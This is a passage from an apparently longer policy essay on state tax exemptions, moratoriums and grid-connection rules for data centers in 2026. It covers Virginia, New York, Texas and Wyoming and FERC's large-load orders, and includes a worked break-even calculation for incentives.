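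Let p be the chance that the waiver decided the location. The state gains R if it did and loses S if it didn't, so the waiver pays on average only if p × R exceeds (1 − p) × S, which happens when p is greater than S/(R + S). If S is $60 million and R is $20 million, the break-even chance is 60/80, or 75 percent.

| Chance that the waiver decided the location | Average gain | Average loss | Net result |
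|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | $0.4 million | $58.8 million | −$58.4 million |
| 25 percent | $5 million | $45 million | −$40 million |
| 75 percent | $15 million | $15 million | $0 |
| 90 percent | $18 million | $6 million | +$12 million |

The first two rows come from the economist Timothy Bartik's *"But For" Percentages for Economic Development Incentives* (2018), which reviewed 30 studies and concluded that a typical incentive changes the decision of between 2 and 25 percent of the firms that receive it. The rest would have made the same choice without it. At those rates, the example state loses most of the money it waives.

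The last row comes from JLARC, which estimated in 2019 that 90 percent of the investment by companies using Virginia's exemption would not have come to the state without it. JLARC had reasons to put its figure so far above Bartik's. The typical incentive Bartik studied is small compared with a firm's other costs, and a factory also needs suppliers and skilled workers nearby. A data center spends most of its money on equipment and can serve customers from many places, so the sales tax has more influence on where it is built. Collins (2026) reports in *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions* that losing the exemption can raise a project's cost by more than 7 percent.

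If the 90 percent figure is right, JLARC's figure of 48 cents on the dollar makes the exemption look worse than it was, because Virginia could not have collected most of the waived tax anyway. Together, the two figures imply that R was about 53 percent of S, which lowers Virginia's break-even chance to about 65 percent. Since 90 percent is above that, the exemption would have paid for itself.

But the 90 percent was a judgment from 2019, when developers could get power in many places. They now go where they can connect to the grid soonest, which should make taxes less decisive. Northern Virginia also has a dense fiber-optic network that other states can't copy with a tax law. I expect the true figure for Virginia today to be well below 90 percent, and the tax may matter even less for a remote state with spare power.

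The number of sites a state gains by waiving the tax also depends on what other states do. If every state waives it, none gains sites from the waiver and each loses the revenue. A state that repeals its exemption alone may still lose projects to its neighbors, but the risk is smaller if several states repeal together.

Supporters of exemptions also count jobs and growth, which the calculation includes only through tax revenue. Cailin Slattery and Owen Zidar's *Evaluating State and Local Business Incentives* (2020) examines large deals with individual firms, which averaged $178 million for 1,500 promised jobs, or about $119,000 per job. It compares the winning places with the runners-up and finds that employment in the firm's own industry rose by roughly the promised number, but it finds no strong evidence of wider growth. By the same measure, a $60 million waiver for a building with 50 permanent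 workers costs $1.2 million per job. The case for a data center tax break therefore depends mainly on tax revenue, much of which goes to the county rather than the state that waived the sales tax.

### The friendly states change their minds

Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, compared two sets of bills from state legislatures and Congress. In the earlier set, from the years up to mid-2025, about 32 percent of the bills created or increased incentives. In the newer set only about 11 percent did. By the end of July 2026 the latest legislative sessions had produced 47 new laws or resolutions. Sixteen of them regulated data centers and nine cut incentives. Bernard tracks these bills for an environmental justice group, but the votes on taxes point the same way:

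- Arizona froze its sales tax exemption through 2029, Priest (2026), in *Data centers dominated 2026 session*, reported.
- Pennsylvania's legislature voted in late June to repeal tax breaks that had stood for five years, according to Corbley (2026), in *Tax Breaks for Data Centers Are Ending, With More States Revoking Them*.
- Virginia adopted the first statewide tax on data centers' electricity use but kept its exemption, as Taylor (2026), in *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive*, explains.
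- Washington's governor, Bob Ferguson, has proposed ending the state's last exemption for new data centers, which needs the legislature's approval.

Some governments have stopped new projects altogether. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. Maine's legislature passed a statewide ban in the spring, but the governor vetoed it. Lawmakers have also proposed moratoriums in Virginia, the industry's largest market, Williamsburg Yorktown Daily reported in October (*Virginia lawmakers propose moratoriums on new data centers*, 2026).

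New York became the first state with a data center moratorium on July 14, 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order. Regulators must set aside incomplete applications for data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more while the state studies their effects. Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026) notes that the order doesn't cover local permits or data centers used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care.

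The order resembles the state's 2022 pause on mining but differs in how it ends. The mining pause had a fixed end date, and because the study was late, the pause expired before anyone had the results. The new pause lasts until its study is complete, so a delay would prolong it. The state's environmental agency would not say whether the order covers Greenidge's plan to become a data center. Some legislators want more than a pause, and a bill with strict permanent rules was on its way to Hochul in early December, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026).

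More surprisingly, Hill County, Texas, south of Dallas, approved a one-year moratorium on data centers in May. Insurance Journal's *Dallas Exurb Hits Pause on Data Centers in Rare Texas Rebuke* (2026) quotes a county commissioner who said that developers had found a "sweet spot" in a state with limited regulation and enforcement. Developers sued, and the county withdrew the moratorium within weeks. FOX 4's *Texas Gov. Abbott calls for regulations on data centers, contrasting previous stance* quotes the top official of another county, who said that legislators had deliberately limited what counties could do.

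That left residents with only the state to complain to. On August 3 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center waiting to join the main Texas grid, and barred new connections until it was finished. The grid operator, ERCOT, had requests for about 474 gigawatts, more than five times its record demand, and data centers made up about 90 percent of them, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). Each project had to disclose its owners, its tax breaks and its sources of power and water. *Texas Gov. Abbott Directs Data Center Audit* (Thornton and Warner, 2026) attributes the order to growing skepticism among otherwise business-friendly politicians.

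Texas has not turned against the industry, however. In September its utility commission dropped a planned nonrefundable connection fee and gave projects more time to start using power (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). State environmental regulators, who had also paused permits on Abbott's orders, resumed their reviews in November (AP, 2026, *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*). ERCOT hoped to complete the audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*).

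### Making large users pay

A utility that builds lines and power plants for a data center needs the data center to stay and pay for them. If the owner cancels the project or uses less power than planned, other customers cover the cost. Bitcoin mines posed a greater risk of this, because a company could load its computers onto trucks and leave when the price fell.

Several states have responded with special rates for data centers. Since 2025, new data centers above 25 megawatts in AEP Ohio's territory have had to pay for at least 85 percent of the power they request, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. Requests then fell from more than 30 gigawatts to about 13. Developers often file the same project in several places, so many of the dropped requests were probably speculative, and a good part of the 474 gigawatts requested in Texas may be too. Virginia's regulators approved a similar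 rate class for Dominion, with 14-year contracts, starting in 2027.

Texas's Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, sets disclosure and curtailment duties for electricity users of 75 megawatts or more (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026). Crypto mines had volunteered to shut down when electricity demand was high in return for payments from the grid. The law can require large new users to cut back in an emergency.

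These rates are probably a better response than a moratorium, because they let a company build if it will pay the cost of serving it. They don't address noise or the wider rise in power prices when demand grows faster than supply.

### Washington wants faster connections

The Federal Reserve refused to give Custodia access to the payment system, whereas federal energy officials want data centers connected to the grid faster. States have traditionally decided how retail customers get power, while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates wholesale sales and transmission across state lines. In late 2025 the Energy Department proposed that FERC take charge of connecting all large users to the interstate transmission system. States objected, and FERC took a less confrontational approach to avoid a long legal fight, according to National Law Review's *FERC "Show Cause Orders" Seek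 to Accelerate Large Load Interconnections* (2026).

On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered the six regional grid operators under its authority to justify their rules for large electricity users or change them. It asked for faster studies, protection against shifting costs to other customers, and new services for users that can cut their demand. Most of Texas is outside that authority because its grid is largely separate from the others.

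FERC has also limited what a grid operator can do. In October it rejected most of PJM's plan to cut off large users that had not arranged matching new power supplies. The commission thought the plan intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). The major grid operators filed new proposals on November 16. PJM now wants to study large users and new power plants together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

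The federal government can also offer its own sites. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its properties, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, for AI data centers and power plants. A county has little power to block a building on federal land. But the developer still needs electricity, and usually state air and water permits, so federal land doesn't let a company avoid the state the way a national trust charter does.

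In crypto and in AI development, the administration's main method has been to change or challenge rules. It has fewer such options for data center siting. It can speed up a grid study, but it can't make a county's voters support a substation. The White House has asked companies to sign a voluntary pledge to protect other electricity customers from higher bills, which Bernard thinks has made it politically easier for Republicans in Congress to support some limits.

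### Wyoming's data centers

Wyoming has done better with data centers than with crypto. Microsoft chose Cheyenne in 2012, six years before the state's first blockchain laws, for its cool climate, cheap power and fiber-optic connections. In 2016 Black Hills Energy's local utility and Microsoft worked out a special rate. The utility buys power on the market for the data centers and can call on their backup generators when supplies are tight, so other customers don't have to pay for a new plant.

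Meta announced an $800 million data center in Cheyenne in 2024 and expected it to support about 100 permanent jobs. That is fewer than the generous estimate of 150 for Wyoming's three crypto banks, but Meta's workers have to be in the state. At the usual assessment rate of 9.5 percent and a combined local levy of about 7 percent, property tax on an $800 million data center would be roughly $5 million a year before its equipment lost value, compared with about $28,000 in fees from all of the state's DAO LLCs. Wyoming waives sales tax on much of the equipment, which reduces the net gain.

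In July 2025 the pipeline company Tallgrass and the data center developer Crusoe announced a campus near Cheyenne that would start at 1.8 gigawatts and could grow to 10. Crusoe began by mining bitcoin with gas that oil producers would otherwise have burned off. Cheyenne's mayor said that even the first stage would use more electricity than all the homes in Wyoming. The developers plan to generate the power themselves, mainly from gas, so that the campus doesn't draw on residents' supply.

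The crypto laws did little to attract these projects, since Crusoe didn't need a Wyoming bank charter and Microsoft arrived before there was one. Wyoming's work on power for miners may prove more useful. *Proposed 2026 Interim Topics* (Rothfuss and Singh, 2026) puts mining, data centers and power contracts in one agenda item for the legislature's blockchain committee. The committee planned to examine whether large users should be able to buy directly from independent generators. Such contracts could protect households from the cost of new plants, but they would leave Cheyenne's residents living beside gas plants that serve a single customer.
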